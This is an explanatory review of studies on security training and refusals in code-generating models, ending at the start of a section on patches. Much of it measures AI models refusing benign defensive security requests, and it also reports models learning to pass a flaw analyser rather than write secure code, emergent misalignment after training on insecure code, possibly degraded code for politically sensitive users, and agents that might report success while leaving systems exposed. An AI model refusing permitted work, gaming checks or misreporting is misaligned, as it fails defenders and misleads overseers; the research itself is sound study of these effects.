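SafeCoder shows how different security training is from refusal training. Jingxuan He and colleagues searched 145 million code changes on GitHub for ones that repaired a vulnerability. They checked the candidates with CodeQL and kept 465 pairs of programs, each with a flawed version and a repaired one. Combining these with an earlier collection gave them 1,268 examples. The two programs in a pair do the same job. In one pair, both create an encryption key, but the flawed version makes it 1,024 bits long and the secure version makes it 2,048.

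Training then concentrates on the few tokens that differ:

*loss on the secure program = −Σ log P(token)*

*loss on the flawed program = −Σ log(1 − P(token))*

*P(token)* is the probability the model gives a token, given everything before it. Suppose the model gives "1024" a probability of 0.7 and "2048" a probability of 0.2. The losses are about 1.2 for "1024" and 1.6 for "2048", and training can reduce both by shifting probability from "1024" to "2048". Each sum covers only the tokens that matter for security. When He and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B on all the tokens instead, 79.9 percent of its code was secure, rather than 92.1 percent.

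Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse certain requests instead of answering them. SafeCoder trains the model to answer every time, but changes details of the answer. A model could therefore learn one of these behaviors thoroughly without learning the other at all.

The table shows large gains, with all six models reaching about 90 percent secure code. However, every model scored lower on HumanEval than it did with ordinary tuning, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, or 1.6 on average. He and colleagues regard this drop as negligible, and only one model scored lower on MBPP. But a drop in all six models is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so security training seems to carry a small alignment tax of its own.

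More seriously, the models mostly learned to avoid the flaws covered in their training. On CWE types outside the training data, SafeCoder raised Mistral-7B's rate of secure code from 57.7 to 67.4 percent, but lowered StarCoder-1B's from 61.4 to 57.4 percent and hardly changed the rates of the other two models that He and colleagues tested. If training on secure code doesn't carry over to other flaws, there is little reason to expect that training on refusals, which is even less related to secure coding, will make code much more secure.

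SafeCoder can also do much more damage than the table shows, as it did when the PurpCode team applied it to an already instruction-tuned model. Jingxuan He and colleagues designed it to run together with instruction tuning and say it doesn't cover such models, which may explain the difference.

Later papers differ on how common such losses are. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) compared several methods using a score that gives credit for security only to the extent that the code works. Many models scored lower with security training than without it. *Secure-Instruct* (2025), which generates its training examples automatically, reports gains in both security and function. Its version of CodeLlama-7B scored 35.6 percent on HumanEval, more than the base model. But ordinary tuning alone brought the same model to 36.8 percent in He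 and colleagues' tests, so the gain over the base model is weak evidence that the security examples did not reduce function.

Some developers use reinforcement learning instead, with a penalty for each flaw that an analyser finds. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes versions in which more severe flaws receive larger penalties. The model then learns to pass the analyser's checks, even if its code has flaws that the analyser misses.

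### Insecure code and a model's values

The quality of a model's code and its values do not seem to be entirely separate. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained aligned models on answers that contained security vulnerabilities. According to a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct.

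In the control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the request presented it as educational. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause it. One plausible explanation is that training a model to give vulnerable programs to unsuspecting users teaches it a kind of betrayal, which generalises, whereas providing the same program for a security lesson is honest.

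The educational control is reassuring for security training because it suggests that a model can study and write vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose without becoming harmful in general. The experiment is less informative about harmlessness training. Betley and colleagues found that training on bad code led to bad behaviour, but it doesn't follow that training for good behaviour leads to good code. Most of the flaws in LSCBench look like oversights that a well-meaning programmer could also make, such as using a default file reader or leaving out a permission check.

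CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examines the opposite effect, that of a model's values on its code. Researchers at CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1. They combined each task with 121 versions of a system prompt that said whom the code was for, and ran every combination five times. Another language model rated how vulnerable each program was. In a sample of 85 programs, it agreed with a human reviewer 91 percent of the time on whether a program was vulnerable.

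CrowdStrike found that 19 percent of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote were vulnerable when the prompt had no added context. The figure was 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also raised the rate by a statistically significant amount. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model on its own, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

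Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result concerning but suspected CrowdStrike of picking the worst cases, because the report gives a figure, 27 percent, for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan or Hong Kong. Each variant produced 250 programs, so 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. A gap of about 20 could easily occur by chance in at least one of 121 variants. The findings for whole groups of variants are more reliable, but CrowdStrike doesn't report how large those effects are.

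CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause. It considers deliberate sabotage unlikely, and suggests that training DeepSeek-R1 to follow Chinese government positions may have led it to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its code as Betley and colleagues' work would predict. Testing this would require a version of the model without the political training, which CrowdStrike didn't have. The sensitive prompts might also be unusual in DeepSeek-R1's training data for other reasons.

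If the explanation is right, a model that has learned from harmlessness training to treat hacking as a forbidden subject might write worse code whenever a prompt mentions hackers, even when it doesn't refuse. CrowdStrike's variants included a "cybersecurity company tracking malicious hackers", which would test this directly, but the report gives no flaw rate for it.

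## Refusals on purpose-built sets of benign security prompts

Ordinary coding tests rarely trigger refusals, so researchers measure over-refusal with benign prompts that sound like an attacker's. They calculate the false refusal rate, which is the share of these prompts that a model refuses.

A model's false refusal rate means little unless we also know how often it refuses harmful prompts, because a model that answers everything, including requests for working malware, has a false refusal rate of zero. Refusing everything would keep a model from helping attackers, but would also make it useless.

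In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refuses benign prompts and how often it gives unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one general collection of prompts, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 refused only 0.26 percent of the benign prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.7 percent of the harmful ones. Airavata, a small Indian model, refused 40.7 percent of the benign prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7 percent of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B had low rates of both, refusing 0.8 percent of the benign prompts and answering 0.16 percent of the harmful ones unsafely.

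These prompts cover many sensitive subjects, and the study gives no separate figures for security. The lack of correlation also doesn't mean that a developer can make a given model stricter without any downside. Developers use different data and methods, and those differences could hide a trade-off within each model.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Code Llama 70B

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced the false refusal rate for security requests. The first version of the benchmark measured how often models complied with requests to help with cyberattacks. But many of its prompts were dual-use, such as requests for help scanning a network's ports to see which services its computers expose.

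They therefore added a set of borderline prompts on a range of security topics, including defence. Each was meant to look malicious to a model without showing any malicious intent. Liu and colleagues, who later used the set, report that it has 750 prompts that ask for code and scripts.

The models tested in 2024 complied with 28 percent of the attack requests on average, down from 52 percent in the first version. The drop could come from better judgement or from refusing more requests of every kind, and the borderline prompts help distinguish the two explanations. Several models refused fewer than 15 percent of the borderline prompts, while Code Llama 70B refused 70 percent, or about 525.

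Code Llama 70B also refused attack requests more often than the other Code Llama models did, but only about as often as other leading models. Its many extra refusals of benign prompts therefore didn't make it clearly safer than models that refused far fewer. The test compares finished models, so it can't show which part of Code Llama 70B's training caused the refusals. Some of the closed models, such as GPT-4, may have had additional filters.

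The scores have other weaknesses. The original software detected refusals by matching text patterns, a method Liu and colleagues consider less accurate than having another language model judge the answers. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of malicious-code test sets, notes that CyberSecEval 2 reports no statistic for agreement between independent labellers.

The review also traces the benchmark's influence on later test sets such as MOCHA. But MOCHA measures usefulness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which would miss most of the refusals that the borderline prompts are designed to find.

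### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues ran the 750 prompts on several 2025 models when they evaluated PurpCode. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model failed to answer, next to its results on 1,000 requests for help with attacks and on XSTest, a general test of over-refusal.

| Model | Benign security prompts not answered (%) | Attack requests answered unsafely (%) | Benign XSTest prompts not answered (%) |
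|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.5 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 0.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on all three tests, so a model can be both safer and more willing to answer than its competitors. Qwen3-32B failed to answer almost six times as many of the benign security prompts as Claude Sonnet 4, yet it gave more unsafe answers. XSTest, the general test, is also a poor guide to security work. DeepSeek-R1 had the worst result on XSTest but the second best on the security prompts, while Qwen3-32B did much worse on the security prompts than on XSTest.

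These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Liu and colleagues detected refusals differently and gave every model a system prompt with safety rules. They also replaced the benchmark's judge for attack requests, which had counted harmless conceptual explanations as help. With their own judge, nearly every model scored close to the maximum, so the attack requests no longer distinguish well between models.

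The newest results come from much more demanding tasks. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, collected 430 pieces of vulnerable software and gave AI agents three separate jobs for each:

1. In the analysis task, the agent reads the code, then finds and explains a flaw.
2. In the proof-of-concept task, it shows that a known flaw is real, for example by making the program crash.
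3. In the exploit task, it uses the flaw to achieve an attacker's goal, such as retrieving private information.

The researchers count every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. For proofs of concept, security experts rated how close a correct answer would come to a working attack, on a scale from 1 to 4. Those rated 1 or 2 count as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones. The two kinds of error go into one score:

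*refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1*

A perfect model scores 1. A model that answers everything scores 0 because it gets 1 for the safe requests and 0 for the risky ones. A model that refuses everything also scores 0.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28 to 62 percent of the safe ones. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.724. It refused only five of the 430 analysis requests, but it refused every request for a proof of concept, including the harmless ones. A fixed rule that allows all analysis and blocks everything else would score 0.733. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused every proof-of-concept request, and nearly half of the analysis requests.

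The other two closed models were more permissive but no better at distinguishing higher-risk proofs of concept from lower-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4 percent of the lower-risk proofs of concept and 13 percent of the higher-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk ones (93 percent) than the higher-risk ones (76 percent).

The three open-weight models refused almost no requests, and GLM 5.3 refused none of its 1,290. On tasks where software could check the results, the three models also completed 59 to 64 percent of the risky requests.

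The high refusal rates for closed models provide little evidence about safety tuning, because 99.5 percent of their 5,614 refusals came from the provider's service, which either stopped the request with a content filter or switched to another model. We can't tell whether the original models would have answered, because the service intervened first. The rates also don't show that models have become many times more cautious since 2025, because asking an agent to attack real software, even harmlessly, is much closer to misuse than asking for a borderline script. For comparison, models refused 12.2 percent of the requests that Campbell and colleagues took from a real cyber defence competition.

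### Refusals in ordinary programming

Everyday programming seems to trigger almost no refusals. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how to protect coding agents from malicious requests and checked whether the protection made them refuse legitimate work. They gave six models 731 task descriptions from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of long software-engineering tasks, and ran each model with five existing defences in turn. Two of the defences screen incoming requests, one marks untrusted text so that the model doesn't follow instructions in it, and two check the agent's actions before they run.

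None of the six models refused any task on safety grounds under any of the five defences. One of those defences, Meta's Llama Guard 3, did raise the average refusal rate for requests to run malicious code, from 11.5 to 46.2 percent.

The paper's own defence, SkillShield, adds up to 10,000 characters of security instructions to the system prompt. Another language model writes these instructions. It either lists concrete warning signs from known attacks, such as particular commands and file locations, or uses cases where an agent wrongly complied to describe the attacker's intentions in more general terms.

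In 32 of 36 combinations of model and instructions, the refusal rate was at most 0.68 percent, or five tasks. All four exceptions used the general descriptions of intent. Qwen3-Coder-Next had the highest rate, refusing 16.3 percent of the tasks, or about 119, when given general descriptions covering cryptography, authentication and input checks. It refused only two when the instructions listed concrete warning signs for the same topics instead. Xiaodong Wu and colleagues think the general descriptions mention signals that benign tasks also contain. A badly worded policy can therefore make a model refuse ordinary tasks without any change to its training.

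The experiment covered only the model's first reply, not whether an agent went on to complete the task. It also included none of the closed models that refused so much in CyberDualEval. Those might do worse, since Anthropic's filter blocked some ordinary requests to build software in LSCBench. Still, the result suggests that refusals have little effect on most coding scores.

### Which prompts are benign?

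A false refusal rate is accurate only if the prompts are correctly labeled as benign. In CyberDualEval, three security experts rated each proof of concept. Pairs of experts gave the same rating in only 52.5 percent of comparisons, though they agreed on whether the request was safe or risky in 82.4 percent. Proofs of concept are unusually hard to classify, but with this much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two models could come from the labels.

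Saebo and colleagues tested the ratings by giving two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asking for a full exploit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with a proof of concept rated 4, compared with 15 without it. Proofs of concept with the lowest rating led to no successes in the nine tasks added for this test. The experts' scale therefore seems to track real risk, even if individual ratings are noisy.

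The content-based approach of Linder and colleagues gives a more detailed way to label requests. Security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious prompts and rated them on several dimensions, ignoring stated intent. They then looked for pairs of prompts with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently, and revised the dimensions until they found no more obvious cases, ending with five. The last column of the table shows how the experts rated a benign request to review a company's DNS settings (DNS translates website names into network addresses) and suggest protections against forged addresses and forged email.

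| Dimension | What it measures | Scale | DNS request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | how much of an attack the answer would carry out | none, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full | none or almost none |
| Offensive risk | how much harm could follow if the user meant harm | negligible, low, medium, high, critical | medium |
| Technical complexity | how much expertise the answer shows | non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert | practitioner |
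| Defensive benefit | how much the answer could improve security | negligible, moderate, significant, essential | significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | how often defenders make such requests | extremely rare, quite uncommon, occasional, quite common, extremely common | quite uncommon |

The first three dimensions estimate how useful an answer is to an attacker. Contribution and complexity indicate how much the answer raises the attacker's chance of success, and risk indicates how bad that success would be. An answer's value to defenders depends on how much it helps them and how many people need it. Complexity matters here too, because an expert answer helps a less experienced defender more.

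The framework doesn't specify which requests to refuse. Linder and colleagues apply three sample policies to the DNS request. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it refuses this one. The other two use all five dimensions and allow it. Refusing the request is therefore an error under two policies and correct under the third, so a model's false refusal rate depends on which policy the test uses. The strict policy looks wrong here because it ignores that the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. Linder and colleagues say that it would block many useful defensive requests.

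Judging requests by their content can also separate ones that look almost the same. For example, one prompt asks how to make software start automatically on Windows, and another asks how to do this on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put them in the same category. Linder and colleagues rate the Windows request as less risky, less complex and much more common, since many ordinary programs start this way.

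The usual alternative is to go by what users say they intend, and models respond to this. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions, including collecting files that might contain passwords and deleting activity logs. The models refused the request that had an openly malicious introduction and complied with the other. Judged on content alone, both requests would get the same ratings and the same decision.

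Stating a legitimate purpose doesn't reliably help honest users either. Saebo and colleagues repeated 50 of their tasks with introductions that described coursework, a security team's work, a penetration test or a benchmark. Three of the five models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37 to 51 percent of the safe requests, down from 53 percent without an introduction. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate on the risky requests fell from 54.5 percent to as low as 20.8 percent.

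Content-based labels also have problems. Irregular, the security company behind the framework, calls it a "structured synthesis of expert judgment, rather than objective measurement" in its summary, *Same Request, Different Outcome*. Experts disagreed about how much skill some tasks require, and where they had worked affected their estimates of how often defenders make a request. The framework also rates each prompt alone, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking parts.

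For penetration testers, the main drawback is that an authorised test and a real attack can have exactly the same content. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to attack simple dummy servers that appeared under the addresses of real websites in areas such as government and healthcare. Refusal rates ranged from 3 percent for Nemotron Super 120B to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex. The researchers count these refusals against a model's usefulness because they knew the servers were fake, but a model given only a hospital's address has good reason to refuse.

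## Refusals of requests from a cyber defence competition

Researchers usually write the benign prompts for refusal tests themselves, so the prompts may not resemble what defenders ask at work. Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, used 2,390 requests that students sent to language models while defending computers under attack. They treated every refusal as a mistake because every request came from a sanctioned competition.

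The National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition is an annual US contest run by the University of Texas at San Antonio. According to UTSA's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup* (2025), the ten finalist teams of 2025 defended the network of a fictional biotechnology firm against security experts while dealing with customers and routine business. Campbell and colleagues don't say which year their requests come from. The 2025 event is a plausible source, since it introduced AI tools and graded teams on how well they used them (Kelly, University of Virginia, 2025). If the requests do come from that event, some students may have asked a chatbot for things they would normally have done themselves.

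### Refusal rates by model, task and wording

The requests went to three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each conversation consisted of one request and one answer. Campbell and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it declined outright, deflected the request (for example, by advising the user to consult a professional), or gave generic guidance without usable detail. By this definition, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2 percent.

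Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 percent and Llama 6.6 percent. The paper refers to "identical defensive contexts", but the total of 2,390 requests isn't a multiple of three, so the three models can't all have answered the same set. If the students chose which model to ask, one model may have received riskier requests than another.

Refusal rates also varied by task. Models refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack), 34.3 percent about malware analysis, 22.7 percent about vulnerability assessment and 18.9 percent about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis.

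To study the effect of wording, Campbell and colleagues searched the requests for 11 words that attackers use, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass". They also searched for signs that the user had permission, such as "blue team" (the defending side) and "authorized". The first column of figures below is theirs. The counts are reconstructed from their percentages.

| Requests | Refused (%) | Number of requests | Number refused |
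|---|---|---|---|
| With an attack word | 30.5 | 118 | 36 |
| Without one | 11.2 | 2,272 | 255 |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8 | about 140 | about 30 |
| Without one | 11.6 | about 2,250 | about 260 |
| With an attack word and a sign of authorisation | 50.0 | 10 | 5 |
| With an attack word only | 28.7 | 108 | 31 |

The reconstruction works because the overall rate is an average of the rates in the two groups. If *s* is the share of requests with an attack word, then

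*30.5 × s + 11.2 × (1 − s) = 12.2,*

which makes *s* about 5 percent. Only 36 refusals in 118 requests fits all the rounded figures.

The 50 percent refusal rate for requests with both features is the highest the paper reports for any group. Campbell and colleagues call this interaction "particularly striking", but the rate comes from only ten requests. Even if signs of authorisation made no difference, five or more of the ten would be refused by chance about 15 percent of the time.

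The difference in refusal rates between requests with and without attack words is much too large to be chance, though its cause is harder to determine. The paper describes the two groups as "semantically equivalent", but the groups were not matched. It compares 118 requests containing words like "exploit" with all the students' other requests, which presumably included many routine questions about settings and passwords. Requests for exploits differ from those questions in substance as well as vocabulary.

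The task figures also depend on the order in which software checked the categories. It assigned each request to the first category whose search terms it matched, and log analysis came last. A request for help finding malware in a log would therefore count under malware analysis, and one about failed passwords in a log would count under credential management. The log category kept only requests without any of the other categories' terms, which helps explain why it had no refusals.

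Some of the search terms are also very loose. As printed, the terms for malware analysis include "virus", so a question about installing antivirus software would count. The terms for firewall configuration include "pf", the name of a firewall program, and those two letters also occur in "helpful".

### What the prediction test can show

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. They converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole text, and trained a classifier on these lists. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on simpler information, such as whether the request contained an attack word. They tested all the classifiers on requests that were not used in training.

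The score, called AUC, is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen refused request as more likely to be refused than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embedding and all labels | 0.842 |
| Embedding only | 0.827 |
| All labels | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack words and signs of authorisation | 0.572 |
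| Task category | 0.569 |

Campbell and colleagues conclude from this that the models respond to more than keywords. They think the models have learned a region of meaning close to harmful requests, and that many legitimate defensive requests fall inside it. The refused requests also cluster together. On average, 32.7 percent of the ten requests most similar to a refused request were also refused, compared with 12.3 percent of the ten most similar to an answered request.

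The low score for keywords is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rare word can't predict much. For a single yes-or-no feature,

*AUC = 0.5 + (share of refused requests with the feature − share of answered requests with it) / 2.*

Attack words appeared in 36 of the 291 refused requests (12.4 percent) and 82 of the 2,099 answered ones (3.9 percent), which gives an AUC of 0.54. Even if the models had refused all 118 requests with an attack word, and the total number of refusals had stayed the same, the AUC would have been only 0.70, the highest value possible with these totals.

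The counts show that about seven in eight refusals involved none of the 11 words, yet the paper calls vocabulary the "dominant predictor" of refusal. Campbell's (2026) summary for Scale AI's website, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, goes further and blames systems that rely heavily on surface-level cues. That explanation fits poorly with the paper's prediction test.

The good score for embeddings has several possible explanations. An embedding reflects a text's topic, style and attack words as well as its meaning. Students under pressure may also have sent nearly the same request several times. If one copy was in the training data and another in the test data, the classifier could score well by recognising it. Repeats would also produce clusters. Campbell and colleagues didn't measure how close the refused requests were to harmful ones, and they acknowledge that it is unclear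 what the boundary represents.

Task category did worst, at 0.569, even though refusal rates by task ranged from zero to 43.8 percent, probably because the categories with extreme rates were small. The paper gives no counts, but a rate of 43.8 percent could mean 7 refusals out of 16 requests.

### Which answers counted as refusals

All these rates are based on phrase matching. The software counted an answer as a refusal if it contained "I can't help", "against my guidelines", "potentially malicious", "could be used for" or any of several similar expressions.

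To check this, three of the authors labelled 200 answers by hand and took the majority view as correct. They agreed well with one another but less well with the software. The software flagged half of the answers as refusals, whereas the authors found refusals in 35 percent, and the two verdicts matched on 80 percent of the answers. These figures imply that the software wrongly flagged 35 answers and missed 5 refusals, so about a third of the answers it flagged weren't refusals.

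Campbell and colleagues take this to mean that their published rates are upper limits. But the sample can't be typical of the whole collection, in which the software flagged 12.2 percent of answers rather than 50. Most likely they picked about 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers. In that case 5 percent of the unflagged answers were really refusals, and there were 2,099 of those:

*estimated refusals = 291 × 0.65 + 2,099 × 0.05 ≈ 294.*

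That is 12.3 percent of all requests, almost the published rate, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. The estimate is rough, since the second term depends on five answers, and the sample is consistent with anything from about 9 to 18 percent. Still, the study's most solid result is that, overall, these three models failed to help with roughly one in eight of the students' requests.

The comparisons between groups are less reliable. If a student asked how to clean an infected server and the model gave full instructions for finding and deleting "potentially malicious" files, the software would record a refusal because of that phrase. Good answers about malware and exploits are likely to contain such phrases, so the mistaken flags are probably concentrated in the groups where the paper reports the highest rates. If they were spread evenly instead, the corrected refusal rates would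 be about 23 percent for requests with attack words and 12 percent for the rest, a ratio of about two compared with the published 2.72. Any concentration in the high-rate groups would reduce the ratio further.

*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026), a study of security agents that cites this work, used a stricter definition of refusal. A response counted only if the model declined all or a necessary part of the task, in visible text, for reasons of safety or policy. A warning followed by full help didn't count.

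Vague answers cause a different error. The paper's total is supposed to include answers that give only generic guidance, but none of the published phrases would detect them, so a vague answer was counted only if it also contained one of those phrases. Campbell's summary calls the 12.2 percent "outright refusal" and says that adding vague answers would raise the figure, but the paper says the figure already includes them.

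### Does claiming permission make things worse?

The finding about authorisation has attracted the most interest because it is the opposite of what a user would expect. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model may treat a justification as a sign that the request is sensitive, or that it may have learned that people trying to get around its safeguards often pretend to be security researchers.

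There are simpler explanations. People are more likely to mention permission when they ask for something that sounds dangerous, so the requests with signs of authorisation may have been riskier. A student whose first request was refused may also have tried again, adding "I'm on the blue team". The earlier refusal would then have caused the claim, which would explain why claims and refusals occur together. The data consist of separate one-answer conversations, so a second attempt would look like a new request.

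The label also covers more than explicit claims of authorisation. It includes phrases such as "our network" and the word "defender", so a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, would count as a sign of authorisation.

To investigate the cause, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite requests to remove these signs while keeping the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, or by about 11 requests. However, they describe rewriting the refused requests, and if they sent only those again, the rate could not have risen. Because a model's answers vary, some refused requests would probably have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. The paper doesn't report a control in which the models received the original requests again, or versions reworded with the claim left in.

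In the only published example, a student asked Llama for a tool that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords every five seconds, for a "competition try-out" meant to "train our cyber athletes". Llama refused, but it helped when the request was reworded to say the tool was for a "cybersecurity challenge" and would "enhance our skills". The new version still mentions a contest, so it isn't clear that the missing authorisation changed Llama's response. A cautious model might also have refused the original request because it was for an attack tool.

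The appendix promises the same kind of test for attack words, as evidence that they cause refusals, but gives no results.

Better evidence that such claims can backfire comes from criminal law. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,000 benign prompts on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without an opening sentence such as "I am a defense lawyer". The prompts were otherwise identical, so riskier questions can't explain a difference in refusals. Claims of legal authority significantly raised refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 and Apertus 8B, while Qwen3 8B hardly refused anything with or without them. On English paragraphs from real Swiss court judgments, a claim to work for a supreme court raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8 to 69.0 percent but made almost no difference to Gemma's, which stayed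 below 1 percent.

Kucherenko and colleagues also tried an opening that told the models to ignore their usual restrictions. Gemma and Apertus refused less often after this opening than after the polite claims of authority. This counts against the idea that models, or at least these two, refuse because they mistake claims of authority for attempts to get around their safeguards.

These models have at most about 8 billion parameters, and results from legal questions may not apply to security questions. In the security tests by Saebo and colleagues, statements of purpose had mixed effects. So a claim of permission can make some models refuse, but the competition data can't show how often this happens to defenders. Testing controlled changes to the wording of security prompts would measure this better.

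### Effects on the students' defence

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals put defenders at a disadvantage, since attackers can use models without safeguards. They have no data on requests from attackers, so they can't tell whether the same models would have refused attackers more often. The methods section describes a comparison of each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have been the most direct test of whether refusals did any damage, but the results section doesn't include it. Students who were refused could reword the question, ask another model or look up the answer, and the study didn't record how often this worked.

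Campbell's summary adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described an attack already under way, but it gives no figures. The paper labelled the requests that described an ongoing attack but reports no result for them. Models refused incident response requests more often than average.

The paper's greatest concern is AI agents that defend a network alone, because an agent may not be able to rephrase a refused request and could leave a system exposed while reporting success. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that a team of up to 32 agents from Anthropic, working with little human help, finished seventh of 11 in the 2026 competition, ahead of four student teams. Refusals evidently didn't stop these agents from defending a network. The article doesn't mention whether they worked under the same safeguards as ordinary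 customers. They also ran on much newer models than the three in the study, whose refusal rates are weak evidence about current models.

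## The same model with and without its refusal behaviour

The three models in the competition study came from three companies, so Campbell and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude refused more than Llama because of its safety tuning or for some other reason. Models from different companies also differ in size, training data and design, and any of these can affect how a model handles security work.

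Comparing two versions of one model avoids most of this problem. Some developers take open-weight models and release altered copies that rarely refuse. Because a copy shares the original's size and training data, neither can explain a difference between the two. Researchers can also run both versions on their own computers, without a company's filters. OpenAI has a similar pair, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. It trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows*.

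This comparison shows the effect of removing refusals from a finished model, which may differ from the effect of never training the model to refuse. Equal scores wouldn't prove that the alignment tax is zero. If safety tuning made the original worse at coding, the copy is probably worse too, since nobody retrained it on code.

### Coverage and answer quality

The most detailed comparison of this kind, which appeared in July 2026, used Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, each paired with a refusal-removed copy released by a third party. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same defensive tasks under the same settings and scored the answers by the same rules. The Gemma pair did every task, but the Qwen pair did only some.

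A model can fail a defender by giving no usable answer or by giving a wrong one. To separate the two, utility can be written as

*utility = coverage × quality.*

Coverage is the share of requests that get a usable answer, and quality is the average score of those answers. Every unusable answer scores zero. A refusal is unusable, but so is an answer in a format the scoring software can't read.

Coverage can fall while quality rises. When asked whether a piece of code contained a vulnerability, the original Qwen gave a usable answer 96.6 percent of the time and the copy 91.7 percent. The copy still scored slightly higher overall, with 56.8 percent compared to 55.7 percent for the original. Dividing each score by coverage shows that the copy was right in about 62 percent of its usable answers and the original in about 58 percent. Since removing refusals didn't raise coverage here, most of the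 unusable answers probably weren't refusals.

### From spotting a flaw to finding its cause

The diagnostic tasks require increasingly precise answers. The model has to say whether code is vulnerable, then name the CWE type, then point to the vulnerable line, and finally identify the cause. The vulnerable line and the cause can be in different places. If a program opens a file whose name came from a user, the vulnerable line may be the one that opens the file, while the cause is a missing check earlier in the code.

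The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three wordings of the request. For lines and causes, only the model's first guess counts.

| Task | Gemma, original | Gemma, copy | Qwen, original | Qwen, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a flaw | 58.4 | 57.2 | 55.7 | 56.8 |
| Name its CWE type | 19.3 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 15.8 |
| Find the line | 9.0 | 10.1 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Find the cause | 29.4 | 28.3 | not tested | not tested |

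Both versions nearly always answered. In the main diagnostic tests, which covered the first three tasks, both versions of Gemma answered about 97 percent of the time, and Qwen answered between 92 and 99 percent of the time. The differences in the table therefore come mostly from answer quality.

The original Gemma was slightly better than its copy at detecting flaws and naming their types, while Qwen's copy was better than the original at both. Both copies were better than the originals at finding the flawed line. The Gemma copy led by only 23 of 2,100 answers, which could easily be chance, but the Qwen copy led by about 60, which is less likely to be chance. The original Gemma's first guess at the cause was right in 53 of 180 cases and its copy's in 51, though the copy's full list of lines overlapped slightly more with the true cause.

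None of the four models was good at this work. If half the code samples were vulnerable, guessing would score 50 percent on detection, and the best version found the right line only one time in ten. A difference of one or two points between tools this unreliable would hardly matter to a defender. The tasks use different collections of code, so the higher scores for identifying causes don't mean causes are easier to find than lines.

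### Producing a working patch

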